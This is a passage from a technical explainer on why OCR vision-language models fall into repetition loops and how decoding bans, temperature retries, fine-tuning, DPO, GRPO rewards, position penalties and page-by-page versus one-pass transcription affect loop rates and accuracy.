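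Banning only longer repeated sequences does less damage. A ban on repeated 20-token sequences would not affect the auction list, because the lot number changes in every row. It would stop the fox loop around the 31st token, since each repetition takes about eleven tokens. But it would also forbid a 21st dot in a row of dots, or an eleventh consecutive empty table cell if each cell takes two tokens. Exempting table tags would allow such tables, but it would also allow loops of empty cells.

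Even when a ban on repeated sequences interrupts a real loop, it doesn't return the decoder to the right place on the page. The model may continue with a slightly altered copy, as Nougat sometimes did without any ban. Loops that contain a rising number can avoid the ban entirely, because any sequence long enough to include the number is new.

### Stopping early and trying again

Early stopping ends a run as soon as a detector finds a loop. It saves computing time and can preserve the text before the loop, but the rest of the page is still missing, so operators usually try the page again.

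That attempt has to differ, because greedy decoding with the same image and prompt will normally produce the same loop. The easiest change is a higher temperature. The table shows its effect on a ten-token sentence if, before the temperature is applied, each copied token has a probability of 0.90 and a single rival token has 0.10.

| Temperature | Probability of copying each token | Average number of further copies |
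|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | about 350 million |
| 0.3 | 0.9993 | about 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.2 |

These figures leave out self-reinforcement. Once self-reinforcement has raised the initial probability to 0.999, the model still produces about 560 further copies on average at a temperature of 0.8. A retry at a higher temperature therefore works mainly by preventing the loop from building up.

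In *olmOCR*, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.8 made repetition less likely. The software retried failed pages up to a set number of times, then fell back on extracting the text stored in the PDF. That fallback is useful for PDFs made on a computer, but a plain scan has no stored text.

The first olmOCR used a default temperature of 0.8. For its successor, Poznanski and colleagues start at 0.1 and retry at a temperature 0.1 higher, up to 0.8, each time the model fails to produce the end-of-sequence token. This change increased the overall benchmark score from 68.2 to 72.8 and the score on long passages of tiny text by ten points. However, the score on tests for long repetitions and characters from the wrong language fell from 97.9 to 96.7. Most of the improvement probably came from the lower starting temperature, which the retries made practical.

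*Mobilizing the Archive* (2026), a study of archival books in languages with very little digital text, applies the same idea to dots.ocr. When an output at temperature 0.1 reached the cap, the researchers retried at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Recognition improved substantially for Korean, traditional Chinese and Hebrew script.

Retries can use a lot of tokens. If attempts at all eight of olmOCR 2's temperatures fail and each runs to a cap of 8,192 tokens, one page uses 65,536 tokens, the equivalent of 47 average pages. Stopping each loop early would save most of those tokens. Higher temperatures also introduce some errors. If the correct token always has a probability of 99.9% before the temperature is applied, sampling at 0.8 picks a wrong token about once every four average pages, while sampling at 0.1 almost never does.

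A more serious problem is that these systems accept a retry once the model ends its output. On the blank 1881 leaf, an attempt that wrote the fox sentence once and then stopped would count as a success. Retries can replace an obvious failure with a plausible one, so pages that needed them deserve a closer check than pages whose transcription finished on the first attempt.

Changing the output format can reduce retries. Poznanski and colleagues trained olmOCR 2 to write its output in YAML instead of JSON (both are formats for structured data), and the retry rate fell sharply. They suspect that JSON makes stopping harder because the model has to keep track of which quotation marks are still open. *olmOCR* also warns that forcing a model to follow a format slightly different from the one it would otherwise produce can cause repetition.

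### Fine-tuning can make loops more common

Retrying a page doesn't make the model less likely to loop on the next one, which is the main argument for further training. The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning on correct transcriptions. Exposure bias limits how much this helps, because correct text contains no examples of recovering from a loop.

*DharmaOCR* uses its 496 Portuguese test pages to compare several kinds of training. The researchers fine-tuned five models on most of a collection of 39,680 pages, either by adjusting all the weights or with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They then trained the fully fine-tuned models further with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). The table shows how many test pages ended in loops.

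| Model | As released | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR 2, 7B | 7 (1.41%) | 5 (1.01%) | 3 (0.60%) | 2 or 3 (0.40% or 0.60%) |
| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 13 (2.62%) | 8 (1.61%) | 5 (1.01%) | 1 (0.20%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 12 (2.42%) | 8 (1.61%) | 10 (2.02%) | 5 (1.01%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3 (0.60%) | 16 (3.23%) | 20 (4.03%) | 7 (1.41%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 168 (33.96%) | 80 (16.13%) | 258 (52.02%) | 20 (4.03%) |

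The paper gives two different figures for olmOCR 2 after DPO.

Full fine-tuning reduced loops in four models but increased them from 3 pages to 16 in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a change unlikely to be due to chance. That model's quality score also rose from 0.549 to 0.819, so it may previously have left out a lot of text and had fewer opportunities to loop. More complete transcription can't explain why the LoRA version of Gemma looped on more than half the pages. LoRA raised Gemma's score from 0.214 to 0.354, while full fine-tuning raised it to 0.640 with far fewer loops.

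Typhoon OCR 2's larger model also looped more often after fine-tuning. Developers who fine-tune a model on their own documents should therefore measure the loop rate again, even if average accuracy has improved.

### Preference training with loops as bad examples

DPO trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same page, one better and one worse. It compares the model's probabilities, p, with those of a frozen copy from before this stage, p₀:

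margin = log [p(better) / p₀(better)] − log [p(worse) / p₀(worse)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The margin starts at 0, which gives a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the better output more likely than it was in the frozen copy, or the worse one less likely. The setting β controls how much the margin has to change.

To make the pairs, the *DharmaOCR* researchers had four fine-tuned models transcribe 23,726 pages. With the reference transcription, this gave five versions of each page and ten possible pairs. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL 235B, scored every version from 0 to 1,000 for completeness, accuracy, formatting and structure. The researchers averaged the four scores and used them to select pairs:

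- They discarded a pair if both versions scored below 800.
- If the better version scored between 800 and 900, they required a gap of at least 400 points.
- If it scored 900 or more, they required a gap of at least 200.

These rules and further quality checks reduced 237,260 possible pairs to 49,170. The researchers deliberately kept looped outputs as the worse version, unless the same output was the better version in another pair.

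The formula doesn't guarantee that a model will stop looping. Suppose the worse output is a loop of 8,000 tokens and β is 0.1. Reducing each token's probability by 1% changes the margin by 80 and brings the loss close to zero. But a copied token whose probability fell from 99.9% to 98.9% would still be the most probable, so greedy decoding would continue the loop.

All five models looped less after DPO. The headline reduction of 87.6%, for Nanonets-OCR2, reflects a fall from eight looped pages to one. If the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction runs from about 7% to 99.7%. The evidence for Gemma is firmer, because its fall from 80 looped pages to 20 gives an interval of 59% to 85%. The other four models together went from 37 looped pages to 15 or 16, a reduction of almost 60%.

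It is less clear that the looped examples caused the improvement. *DharmaOCR* doesn't include a version of DPO without them, and the other pairs also rewarded complete, accurate transcriptions. The researchers also describe inconsistently how they chose the final DPO settings, referring to benchmark performance in one place but stating in another that the benchmark played no part in model selection. If they did use the benchmark's 496 pages to choose the settings, the reported loop rates are probably somewhat too low.

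DPO changed the quality scores of the three best models by at most 0.004, while Qwen2.5-VL 3B's score fell from 0.819 to 0.793. So a model can loop much less without transcribing more accurately overall.

Compression can also undo the improvement. Storing the weights of the DPO-trained Nanonets model at 4 bits each to save memory increased the number of pages with loops from one to 55. One 8-bit format kept the number at one, while another raised it to nine. A loop rate measured on the original model may therefore not apply to the compressed version that an operator runs.

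### Rewards for finishing the page

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs, so it can penalise the loops that the model produces. Most of these OCR projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model transcribes the same page several times and receives a reward for each attempt. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

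When training compares a model's attempts at the same page, the model learns nothing if every attempt earns the same reward. A penalty for loops therefore works only if some attempts loop and others don't. If 3% of attempts loop and the model makes eight attempts per page, only about 22% of pages will produce at least one loop. *Typhoon OCR 2* reports a pilot to choose sampling settings that would expose such failures.

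Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, penalize loops in two ways when training Tencent's 1-billion-parameter model of the same name. An attempt gets zero reward if it exceeds the maximum output length for its task or ends with the same short sequence of tokens repeated several times. Otherwise, the reward depends on edit distance for ordinary text and on separate measures for tables and charts.

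The penalty for repeated endings could also apply to a correct transcription that ends in a row of dots or a list of identical entries. This is less of a risk for tables in HTML, the markup language of web pages, because a finished table ends with closing tags rather than repeated cells. A model stuck in a loop of empty cells never writes those tags, so the penalty still applies.

Zero rewards could also teach a model to stop early. Suppose it has transcribed 80% of a page correctly and the rest is a difficult table. Stopping would earn about 0.8 under a reward based on edit distance. If continuing has a 10% chance of causing a loop and otherwise gives a perfect transcription, the expected reward is 0.9, so continuing is better. If the chance of a loop is 30%, the expected reward is only 0.7, and stopping is better. In general, if the model has completed a share f of the page and the chance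 of a loop is q, stopping pays when

f > 1 − q

The incentive to skip text is strongest near the end of a page, where the model might leave out a footnote or the last rows of a table. It would exist even without the special penalties, because a long loop already reduces a reward based on edit distance to nearly zero, even if the loop follows a perfect transcription. The special penalties matter more for short loops. Setting the maximum length too low would create a different problem, because a complete transcription of a dense page would also receive no reward.

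Li and colleagues' main results do not include a loop rate or a version trained without the penalties, so they don't show whether the penalties reduced loops or increased omissions. *Typhoon OCR 2* provides better evidence. Its reward is

r = 0 if the output reaches the cap without ending

r = m × max(0.6, 1 − 0.1k) otherwise

Here m measures accuracy against the full reference, and k is the number of types of formatting or repetition error. A model could in theory avoid the zero by looping for a while and then stopping, but this would not have hidden the loops in the developers' tests, which searched the text itself for them. After GRPO, the average share of pages with loops, measured on 320 pages, fell from 3.2% to 0.7% in the larger model. Loops also fell in the smaller one.

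The improvement over the larger model before any fine-tuning is small, from an average of 3.0 looped pages to 2.3. RL mostly removed the loops that fine-tuning had added.

These results show no sign that RL taught the model to stop early, and RL helped with the Thai textbook page for which the model had output only a page number. But a few missing last lines would hardly affect an average score. A direct test would compare how often the last tenth of each page is missing before and after RL.

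olmOCR 2's reward separates finishing from accuracy. Poznanski and colleagues reward the share of tests that an output passes, such as whether a given phrase appears, and give a separate reward for producing the end-of-sequence token. A one-line output can earn the reward for ending but will fail most of the other tests. A loop after a correct transcription loses the reward for ending but can still pass many tests, so this reward may penalise late loops less severely than a zero would.

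### Giving every token a place on the page

An earlier approach, *LOCR* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), gave the decoder in the small version of Nougat a record of the positions it had already covered on the page. The researchers had noticed that when the layout was complicated, Nougat's attention failed to settle on the right place and the model then began to repeat itself.

LOCR predicts the current token and the position of the next one at the same time. It divides the page into a grid, scores each cell, and uses the chosen position to guide the next prediction. To discourage the model from returning to the same place, Sun and colleagues adjust the scores:

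new score = old score + n × log σ

Here n is the number of tokens the model has already placed in that cell. The setting σ ranges from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to the function σ in DPO. At σ = 0.85, ten earlier tokens reduce a cell's odds to about 20% of what they were. Setting σ = 1 removes the penalty. The table shows the share of pages with repetition for research papers like those in the training data and for two other sets of papers.

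| Model | arXiv papers | Quantum physics | Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nougat, larger version | 4.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| LOCR, no penalty | 7.5% | 18.1% | 8.8% |
| LOCR, σ = 0.85 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| LOCR, σ = 0.75 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

Without the penalty on cells it had already visited, LOCR repeated itself more than Nougat did, so predicting positions was not enough to prevent loops. Adding the penalty reduced repetition and also improved accuracy, lowering the edit distance on the arXiv pages from 0.153 to 0.125 at σ = 0.85.

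This rule handles repeated text much better than an n-gram ban does. The two "sold" entries in the auction list are in different places, so the model can write both without a penalty. Print density matters instead, because several tokens may belong in the same cell. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend a σ between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the page.

They also describe a penalty for cells with little variation between pixels, which are probably blank. This could keep the decoder out of margins, but it would not help much on a completely blank page, because giving every cell the same penalty doesn't change their relative scores, and the model still has to choose one.

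The method needs much more detailed training data than ordinary OCR. Sun and colleagues automatically coloured each word and symbol differently in the source files of research papers, then used the colours to find its position on the finished page. This produced 77 million pairs of text and position from about 125,000 pages. Old scans have no such source files, so making the same data for them would be much harder. LOCR's training also differed from Nougat's in other ways, such as skipping up to five tokens where Nougat replaced tokens at random. But the three LOCR rows differ only in the penalty, so they are good evidence that the penalty works.

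### Copying unusual text faithfully

A model that never loops can still change the text it transcribes. In *Hawkeye*, fine-tuning halved one model's loop rate on small print without reducing other unsupported words. Li and colleagues tested HunyuanOCR-1.5 on CHAOS-Bench, 500 pages from academic papers in which they had changed one character in two or three words per page. Although the model had been trained with rewards for accuracy and penalties for loops, it copied only 14.15% of the altered words, averaged by page. That was the best result among six models, and the next best copied 6.33%.

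These rates are surprisingly low, given that olmOCR 2 misread only about 5% of the scrambled words in Lee and colleagues' test. The tests used different models and page images. Changing a single letter also leaves a word closer to its normal spelling than scrambling does, so the language prior may restore that spelling more easily. It is not clear which difference matters most.

Edit distance gives a model very little incentive to copy altered words exactly, since correcting four altered letters on a page of 3,500 characters lowers the score by only about 0.1%. On pages with altered words, *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases half the reward on edit distance and half on the share of those words that the model copied exactly. Correcting all four letters then lowers the reward from 1 to about 0.5.

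GAD-RL combines GRPO with help from a second model, the teacher, which sees the correct transcription instead of the page image. At each point in the student model's output, the teacher supplies probabilities for the next token, and the student is trained to bring its own probabilities closer to them. This helps early in training, when the student rarely produces an altered word, so there are few successes to reward.

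The teacher can become harmful later in training. Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with the tokens that a student trained by GRPO alone wrote for altered words. At first, helpful signals outnumbered harmful ones by about 12.6 to 1. After 300 training steps, there were almost nine harmful signals for each helpful one, because the student was usually right by then and the teacher often gave the student's correct tokens a lower probability. GAD-RL therefore reduces the teacher's influence on a page as the student's average reward rises, and turns it off once any of the student's eight attempts earns a reward of at least 0.95.

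The table shows the share of altered words in CHAOS-Bench that two models with 2 billion parameters copied correctly.

| Training | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02% | 2.35% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.63% | 38.04% |
| GRPO | 51.47% | 52.55% |
| GRPO with a constant teacher | 55.49% | 41.67% |
| GAD-RL | 59.92% | 56.37% |

Most of the improvement came from training on altered words, whatever the method, since supervised fine-tuning and GRPO also produced large gains. GAD-RL added another 8.45 points for Qwen3.5 and 3.82 for Qwen3-VL, though the smaller gain could be partly due to chance. Qwen3.5's general accuracy, measured on OmniDocBench, rose from 80.06 to 91.18, slightly more than with GRPO alone.

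The models had to learn to spell out altered words in smaller pieces. On a separate set of 1,000 synthetic pages, the average number of tokens that the student trained by GRPO alone used for each altered word rose from 1.22 to 3.79 during training. By the end, it copied 98.06% of these words correctly, compared with 51.47% on CHAOS-Bench. The synthetic pages came from the same process as its altered training pages. Much of what the model learned therefore did not transfer to other pages.

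Wang and colleagues did not measure loops, and their reward for altered pages would be a poor way to prevent them. Suppose a model copies the whole page correctly, including the altered words, then loops until its output is ten times as long as the page. It receives 0.05 for edit distance and 0.5 for the altered words, a total of 0.55. An otherwise accurate transcription with four silent corrections receives about 0.5. The unaltered pages, which made up 60% of the training set, would still discourage loops because their reward depends entirely on edit distance.

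A prompt can reduce rewriting without training. Lee and colleagues told two models that a page might contain typos or random characters, and asked them to copy everything exactly. For Qwen3-VL 4B, errors caused by scrambled words fell from 2.04% to 1.07%, but the word error rate on unaltered pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. The instruction is therefore more useful for documents where the original spelling matters, such as old letters, than for large collections of ordinary print.

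## One long run or page by page

The number of pages transcribed in one run determines how much text a loop can ruin, while decoding rules and training affect how often loops start. Working page by page confines an error to its page, but a single run over many pages can keep together paragraphs, tables and headings that page breaks cut apart. Most OCR systems work page by page, but in 2026 the Chinese company Baidu released two models that transcribe many pages in one run.

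### What one loop costs in a 300-page book

Suppose a model loops on 0.4% of pages and has to transcribe a book of 300 pages. With a separate run for each page, it loses 300 × 0.004 = 1.2 pages on average. If it writes the whole book in one run and never recovers from a loop, it loses page i whenever a loop begins on that page or an earlier one. The average loss is then

Σᵢ (1 − 0.996ⁱ) ≈ 126 pages, for i = 1, 2, …, 300

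If the risk of a loop is the same on every page, transcribing the book in a single long run and transcribing it page by page both have a 70% chance of producing at least one loop. But a loop in a single long run loses about 180 pages on average. Dividing the book into shorter runs reduces the loss.

| Pages per run | Number of runs | Average pages lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 30 | 6.5 |
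| 100 | 3 | 53 |
| 300 | 1 | 126 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the model never recovers. If it had a 50% chance of returning to the text at each new page, the single run would lose only about 2.4 pages, but a looping decoder normally never reaches the next page.

Separate runs have practical advantages too. A program can retry one failed page without redoing the other 299, and it can process many pages at the same time. A single run has to write about 420,000 tokens one after another, for pages of average length. If the model invents a name on one page, separate runs also keep that name out of the context for the next page.

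### What page breaks cut apart

A model that works page by page may receive the second half of a table without its column headings, or the end of a sentence without its beginning. *MPDocBench-Parse* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models handle such breaks, using 433 documents in English and Chinese with 3,246 pages in total. The overall score averages eight measures, including ones for plain text, split paragraphs, split tables and heading hierarchy.

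Headings are the hardest of these, because the level of a heading can depend on others many pages earlier. No model scored above 51 out of 100 on them. In one economic report, FireRed-OCR found almost every heading but put subsections on the same level as their parent sections, and scored 25%.

Software can rejoin some of the pieces after a page-by-page run. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) describes a system that compares the last table on each page with the first table on the next. If their columns are compatible, a model receives the rows on either side of the break and helps merge them. *MinerU-Popo* (2026) presents a separate model for such repairs. For each column, it classifies the two cells at the break as halves of one cell, such as a split date, or as cells from different rows.

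Transcribing each page separately and then merging the output works well for tables split across pages. MinerU2.5 and PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, which merge tables this way, scored 88.1 and 83.1 on split tables in Zhou and colleagues' test, while none of the other 17 models scored above 65. But a merged table can score well on this test even if some of its cells are wrong.

Paragraphs that cross pages remain a problem. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 had an edit distance of 0.095 on paragraphs split within a page, for example between columns, but 0.286 on those split between pages, which was about the same as most of the other models.

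Giving a model all the pages at once doesn't fully solve the problem, because the encoder usually processes each page separately. In *DocSEAM*, Nguyen and Loy (2026) cut every page of two document collections in half, either at a white space or through a table or paragraph, and had a 9-billion-parameter model answer questions about the documents. Its accuracy on the two collections was 1.2 and 1.6 points lower when the cuts went through the content. With an added module that lets each page's visual tokens draw on the neighbouring pages, the differences were 0.8 and 0.7 points. These effects are small (1.2 points is 13 questions out of 1,082), but answering questions may depend less on page breaks than transcription does.

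### Unlimited OCR and its 128-token window

Baidu released its first one-pass model, Unlimited OCR, in June 2026. In *Unlimited OCR Works* (2026), Yin, Liu and colleagues compare it to a person copying a book by hand, who looks at the source and the last few words written but doesn't reread the whole copy. They started with DeepSeek-OCR and changed its decoder so that each new token can attend to all the visual tokens and the prompt, but only to the last 128 output tokens.

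If the visual tokens and prompt occupy positions 1 to L, output token t can attend to the positions

N(t) = {1, …, L} ∪ {j : max(L + 1, L + t − n) ≤ j ≤ L + t − 1}

The first set never changes during a run. The second is a window of n = 128 tokens that moves forward with the output. The model has to store vectors only for tokens that it may still use, so after T output tokens the number of stored positions is

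L + min(n, T)

An ordinary decoder stores all the visual tokens and all the text tokens it generates. Unlimited OCR uses 256 visual tokens per page in multi-page runs, so 20 pages need 5,120. If their transcription takes 28,000 tokens, an ordinary decoder stores 33,120 tokens by the end, while Unlimited OCR stores 5,248. Both totals exclude the prompt.

The window also limits attention dilution, because at most 128 output tokens compete with the image for attention. But the current page's visual tokens still compete with those of the other pages, and in a 20-page run they make up only 5% of all visual tokens.

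Unlimited OCR scored 93.2 on version 1.5 of OmniDocBench, compared with 87.0 for DeepSeek-OCR. Yin and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the short attention window, but they also trained the model on about 2 million more examples. They did not train a version with ordinary attention on the same data, so the result shows that a short window can be enough to transcribe a page, but not that it improves accuracy.

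### Why errors rose in longer runs

Yin and colleagues also tested the model on novels, papers and other documents of different lengths, with at least ten in each group. They measured edit distance and the share of 20-token and 35-token sequences in the output that were distinct. A loop lowers that share because it repeats sequences.

| Pages in the run | Edit distance | Distinct 20-token sequences | Distinct 35-token sequences |
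|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.045 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 10 | 0.053 | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| 15 | 0.079 | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 0.057 | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 40 or more | 0.107 | 96.1% | 96.9% |

They found that most of the repeated errors occurred where the text was too small to read clearly. They blame the resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels per page, not the short window.

In the online discussion *OCR using official space is poor. User error or space error?*, one user reports that the model read only the top panel of a tall comic page and then began to repeat itself. After the user cut the page into four strips, the model transcribed five in twelve lines, up from about one in twelve. This supports the idea that resolution matters, but the user tested only one page, on a compressed version of the model.

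But small text alone doesn't explain why errors rose with the number of pages. Every multi-page run used the same resolution per page, so a page was as legible in a 40-page run as in a two-page run. Either the length of the run made errors worse, or the longer documents were harder to transcribe for some reason, such as smaller print.

Longer runs could produce worse transcriptions even if the risk per token stays the same. If the model loops on 0.4% of pages and never recovers, it loses 0.6% of the pages in two-page runs and 7.8% in 40-page runs. That difference, 0.072 as a fraction, is close to the observed rise in edit distance, 0.071. The match may be a coincidence, since one very bad transcription in a group of ten could cause the same rise.

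Some transcriptions may also have reached the model's length limit. The instructions on Baidu's *Unlimited OCR* page set a maximum length of 32,768 tokens. If this covers both visual tokens and output, as such limits usually do, a 40-page document leaves room for only about 560 output tokens per page, so 40 average pages of 1,400 tokens would not fit. The longest documents in the test must therefore have had little text per page, unless the test used a different limit or some transcriptions were cut off.

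The same limit affects training. Yin and colleagues made their multi-page examples by joining 2 to 50 separately labelled pages, with a marker between pages, and fitting each example into 32,000 tokens. The examples with the most pages must therefore have had short pages. Labels made this way would not normally show the model how to join a table or paragraph across a page break, which is the main reason to transcribe a document in one run.

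### A ban on repetition in the recommended settings

In addition to the short window, Baidu's instructions for multi-page runs protect against loops by banning any 35-token sequence that has already appeared in the last 1,024 tokens. The fox loop would trigger the ban at around the 46th token. A standard clause repeated two pages later would normally be far enough from its first appearance to be allowed.

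vLLM's *Unlimited OCR* guide, written for a popular program for running models, lists the ban as required. The user who cut up the comic page also attributes the repetition to software that leaves it out, and reports that a repetition penalty and a lower output cap stopped the loop.

The ban makes the share of distinct 35-token sequences harder to interpret, because it prevents the kind of repetition that this measure counts. Yin and colleagues do not say whether they used the ban in their test. If they did, the repeated sequences in the longest runs must have been more than about 1,000 tokens apart, and the measure would not have counted loops that the ban had turned into slightly altered copies.

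### Loops longer than the window

No experiment has tested how a short window affects loops of different lengths, but the way the model works suggests some possibilities.

A 128-token window still holds about eleven copies of the fox sentence, which is probably enough for self-reinforcement to sustain such a short loop.

When a repeated paragraph is 300 tokens long, however, the beginning of the first copy is outside the window by the time the decoder starts the second, so the decoder can't copy it directly. This should weaken self-reinforcement but not remove it completely, because the vectors inside the window already contain information from earlier tokens. Each decoder layer can bring in information from another 128 tokens back, so twelve layers could in principle connect tokens about 1,500 positions apart.

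However, a short window could also cause long loops by making it harder for the model to keep its place. Suppose a contract has the same 200-token clause on pages 3 and 9. When the decoder finishes the clause on page 9, it can attend to the images of both pages and to its last 128 tokens, which are the same as when it finished the clause on page 3. If it continues with the text that follows the clause on page 3, it will transcribe pages 3 to 9 again, reach the same clause and might go back once more.

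This resembles the loops in Fu and colleagues' Markov chain, where each word depends only on the one before it. The comparison isn't exact, because information from before the clause can still reach the decoder through its layers, and the position of each output token keeps changing. Such a loop would be hard to stop. Each pass would take thousands of tokens, so a ban on repeats within the last 1,024 tokens would never apply. Checking only the last 500 characters would also miss the loop.

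### How Unlimited OCR 2 narrows its view

Unlimited OCR 2, released in October 2026, greatly reduces the number of visual tokens the decoder uses at each step. *Unlimited OCR Works 2* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes.

The model first selects a page. It divides the visual tokens into blocks, and each output token can use only blocks that contain part of the current page. A block can straddle a page break, so the output token may also use a little of the neighbouring page. The model probably identifies the current page from the page markers in its output, since the settings for this attention method include the marker. If so, a missing or extra marker could make the decoder use the wrong page.

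The model then summarises each block within that page as a vector, compares the vector with the token it is about to predict, and keeps the few blocks with the highest scores. It also keeps a fixed window of recent tokens. According to Baidu's *Unlimited-OCR* (2026) page, which covers the new model, the resulting set has a fixed size, such as 512 tokens. At about 100 pages, each step is 5.6 times as fast as with the first model's attention method.

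Finally, the software divides a long document into chunks that overlap by one page. For each new chunk, it reuses the stored vectors for the shared page and for the end of the previous transcription, and deletes the rest. On MarathonDocBench, Baidu's own benchmark of very long documents, this reduced peak memory for stored vectors from 47 GB to 1.77 GB.

Selecting one page at a time should largely prevent the contract loop, because the decoder can no longer confuse the clause on page 9 with the image of page 3. It also removes much of the difference between one-pass and page-by-page transcription, because the decoder relies mainly on one page image and some recent text at each step. A page-by-page system could provide similar input by supplying the last lines of the previous page with each new image.

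In what Baidu calls "one-shot" parsing, the user sends the whole document in one request, but with the recommended settings the server processes it ten pages at a time. If those ten pages include the one that consecutive chunks share, a 300-page book takes 34 chunks. Baidu warns that smaller chunks make the model worse at joining text and tables, because content that crosses from one chunk to the next loses its context.

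Splitting the book into chunks could confine a loop to part of it, but each chunk receives text from the end of the previous one. If that text is already repeating, self-reinforcement could continue the loop in the new chunk. Checking the end of each chunk for repetition before passing it on would reduce this risk.

Baidu's settings also limit each page to 20,000 output tokens. If the software moves to the next page when the model reaches this limit, a loop might ruin only one page, as it would in separate runs. However, the example program limits the whole run to 8,000 tokens times the number of pages. For a two-page document, that total is 16,000, so a loop on the first page would end the run before reaching the page limit. Baidu reports neither how often the model loops nor any test of how well it recovers.

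### Results on documents of up to 30 pages

The table compares the MPDocBench scores of both Baidu models with those of the two page-by-page systems that merge tables afterwards. Documents in MPDocBench have up to 30 pages. The scores for the page-by-page systems come from Zhou and colleagues, and those for the Baidu models from Wei, Wu and colleagues.

| System | Overall score | Edit distance, text | Edit distance, split text | Split tables | Headings |
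|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5 | 76.7 | 0.059 | 0.328 | 88.1 | 36.9 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 80.8 | 0.047 | 0.147 | 83.1 | 46.8 |
| Unlimited OCR | 61.9 | 0.167 | 0.605 | 60.8 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited OCR 2 | 84.6 | 0.052 | 0.100 | 89.5 | 60.1 |

The first Unlimited OCR did much worse than the page-by-page systems, especially on split text, so one long run doesn't guarantee that a model will join the pieces. Unlimited OCR's edit distance for ordinary text was also about three times as high as in Yin and colleagues' own test of ten-page documents, which suggests that their documents were easier.

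Unlimited OCR 2 had the best overall score, 3.8 points above PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, although its plain text was slightly less accurate. Headings account for about 44% of that lead. It isn't clear that the single run produced this gain. Wei, Wu and colleagues write that the model's attention method does not preserve information about the whole document, which limits its understanding of heading hierarchies. They also refined the training labels with MinerU-Popo to improve document structure.

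The lower edit distance for split text is also ambiguous, because only 27.2% of the split passages in MPDocBench cross a page break, and Baidu does not report those separately from splits within a page. If Unlimited OCR 2 handled splits within a page as well as PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 did, its edit distance for splits between pages would be about 0.11, far better than PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's 0.286. But if it reached 0.03 within pages, its result between pages would be no better than PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's. According to Baidu's instructions, the program that processes the model's raw output also has merging rules, so some of the joining may happen after the run, as in page-by-page systems.

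### Results on documents of 103 to 300 pages

Wei, Wu and colleagues built MarathonDocBench from 100 documents of 103 to 300 pages each. They tested Unlimited OCR 2 and eight general-purpose models on both benchmarks. The table shows six of the nine.

| System | Overall score, MPDocBench | Overall score, MarathonDocBench | Text edit distance, MPDocBench | Text edit distance, MarathonDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
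| Unlimited OCR 2 | 84.6 | 77.1 | 0.052 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.3 | 22.9 | 0.057 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.3 | 28.6 | 0.081 | 0.519 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.8 | 27.0 | 0.070 | 0.516 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.0 | 7.5 | 0.111 | 0.860 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.8 | 33.7 | 0.162 | 0.475 |

The eight general models scored between 61 and 78 on MPDocBench and between 8 and 34 on MarathonDocBench. Baidu's Unlimited OCR 2 lost only 7.5 points from the first benchmark to the second, which is strong evidence that it can transcribe a very long document to the end.

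Wei, Wu and colleagues also describe the model's accuracy as "length-invariant", but its text edit distance doubled between the two benchmarks. Its score fell from 89.5 to 71.1 for split tables and from 60.1 to 48.2 for headings. The scores for formulas and figures hardly changed.

The benchmarks contain different documents, so the length of the run may not be why the edit distance doubled. Zhou and colleagues found that systems that process a page in stages also scored about 3 points lower on documents of 17 or more pages than on those with up to four. Long runs are unlikely to explain that drop, because these systems transcribe short pieces. A few complete failures could also have doubled the edit distance. If five or six of the 100 documents failed completely and the rest were as accurate as those in MPDocBench, the average would be about as high as the one measured.

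The general models' low scores are also hard to interpret. Wei, Wu and colleagues attribute their decline mainly to attention spreading too thinly over long contexts, but an output cap could have a similar effect. A 200-page document with 1,400 tokens per page needs 280,000 output tokens. With a cap of 65,536, a model could write only about 47 pages, and even a perfect transcription of those pages would have an edit distance of 0.77 for the whole document. The general models' edit distances ranged from 0.475 to 0.860, which is what we would expect if they had transcribed 14% to 53% of the text correctly and left out the rest.

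The general models could also have skipped pages, summarised them or fallen into loops. The paper gives no output caps, loop counts or omission rates for these models, so the scores don't show which of these failures occurred. Running the general models on the same ten-page chunks as Unlimited OCR 2 would show how much of the gap comes from the length of the run.

MarathonDocBench also lacks results for any page-by-page system. Baidu used one to draft the benchmark's annotations, which people and other models then corrected, so such systems can process these documents. Baidu also took training labels for Unlimited OCR 2 from MinerU2.5-Pro and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, but did not include either in its comparisons. These are newer versions of the two page-by-page systems that did best on split tables. Without page-by-page results, the benchmark can't show whether one request for 300 pages gives a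 better transcription than 300 separate runs joined by a program.
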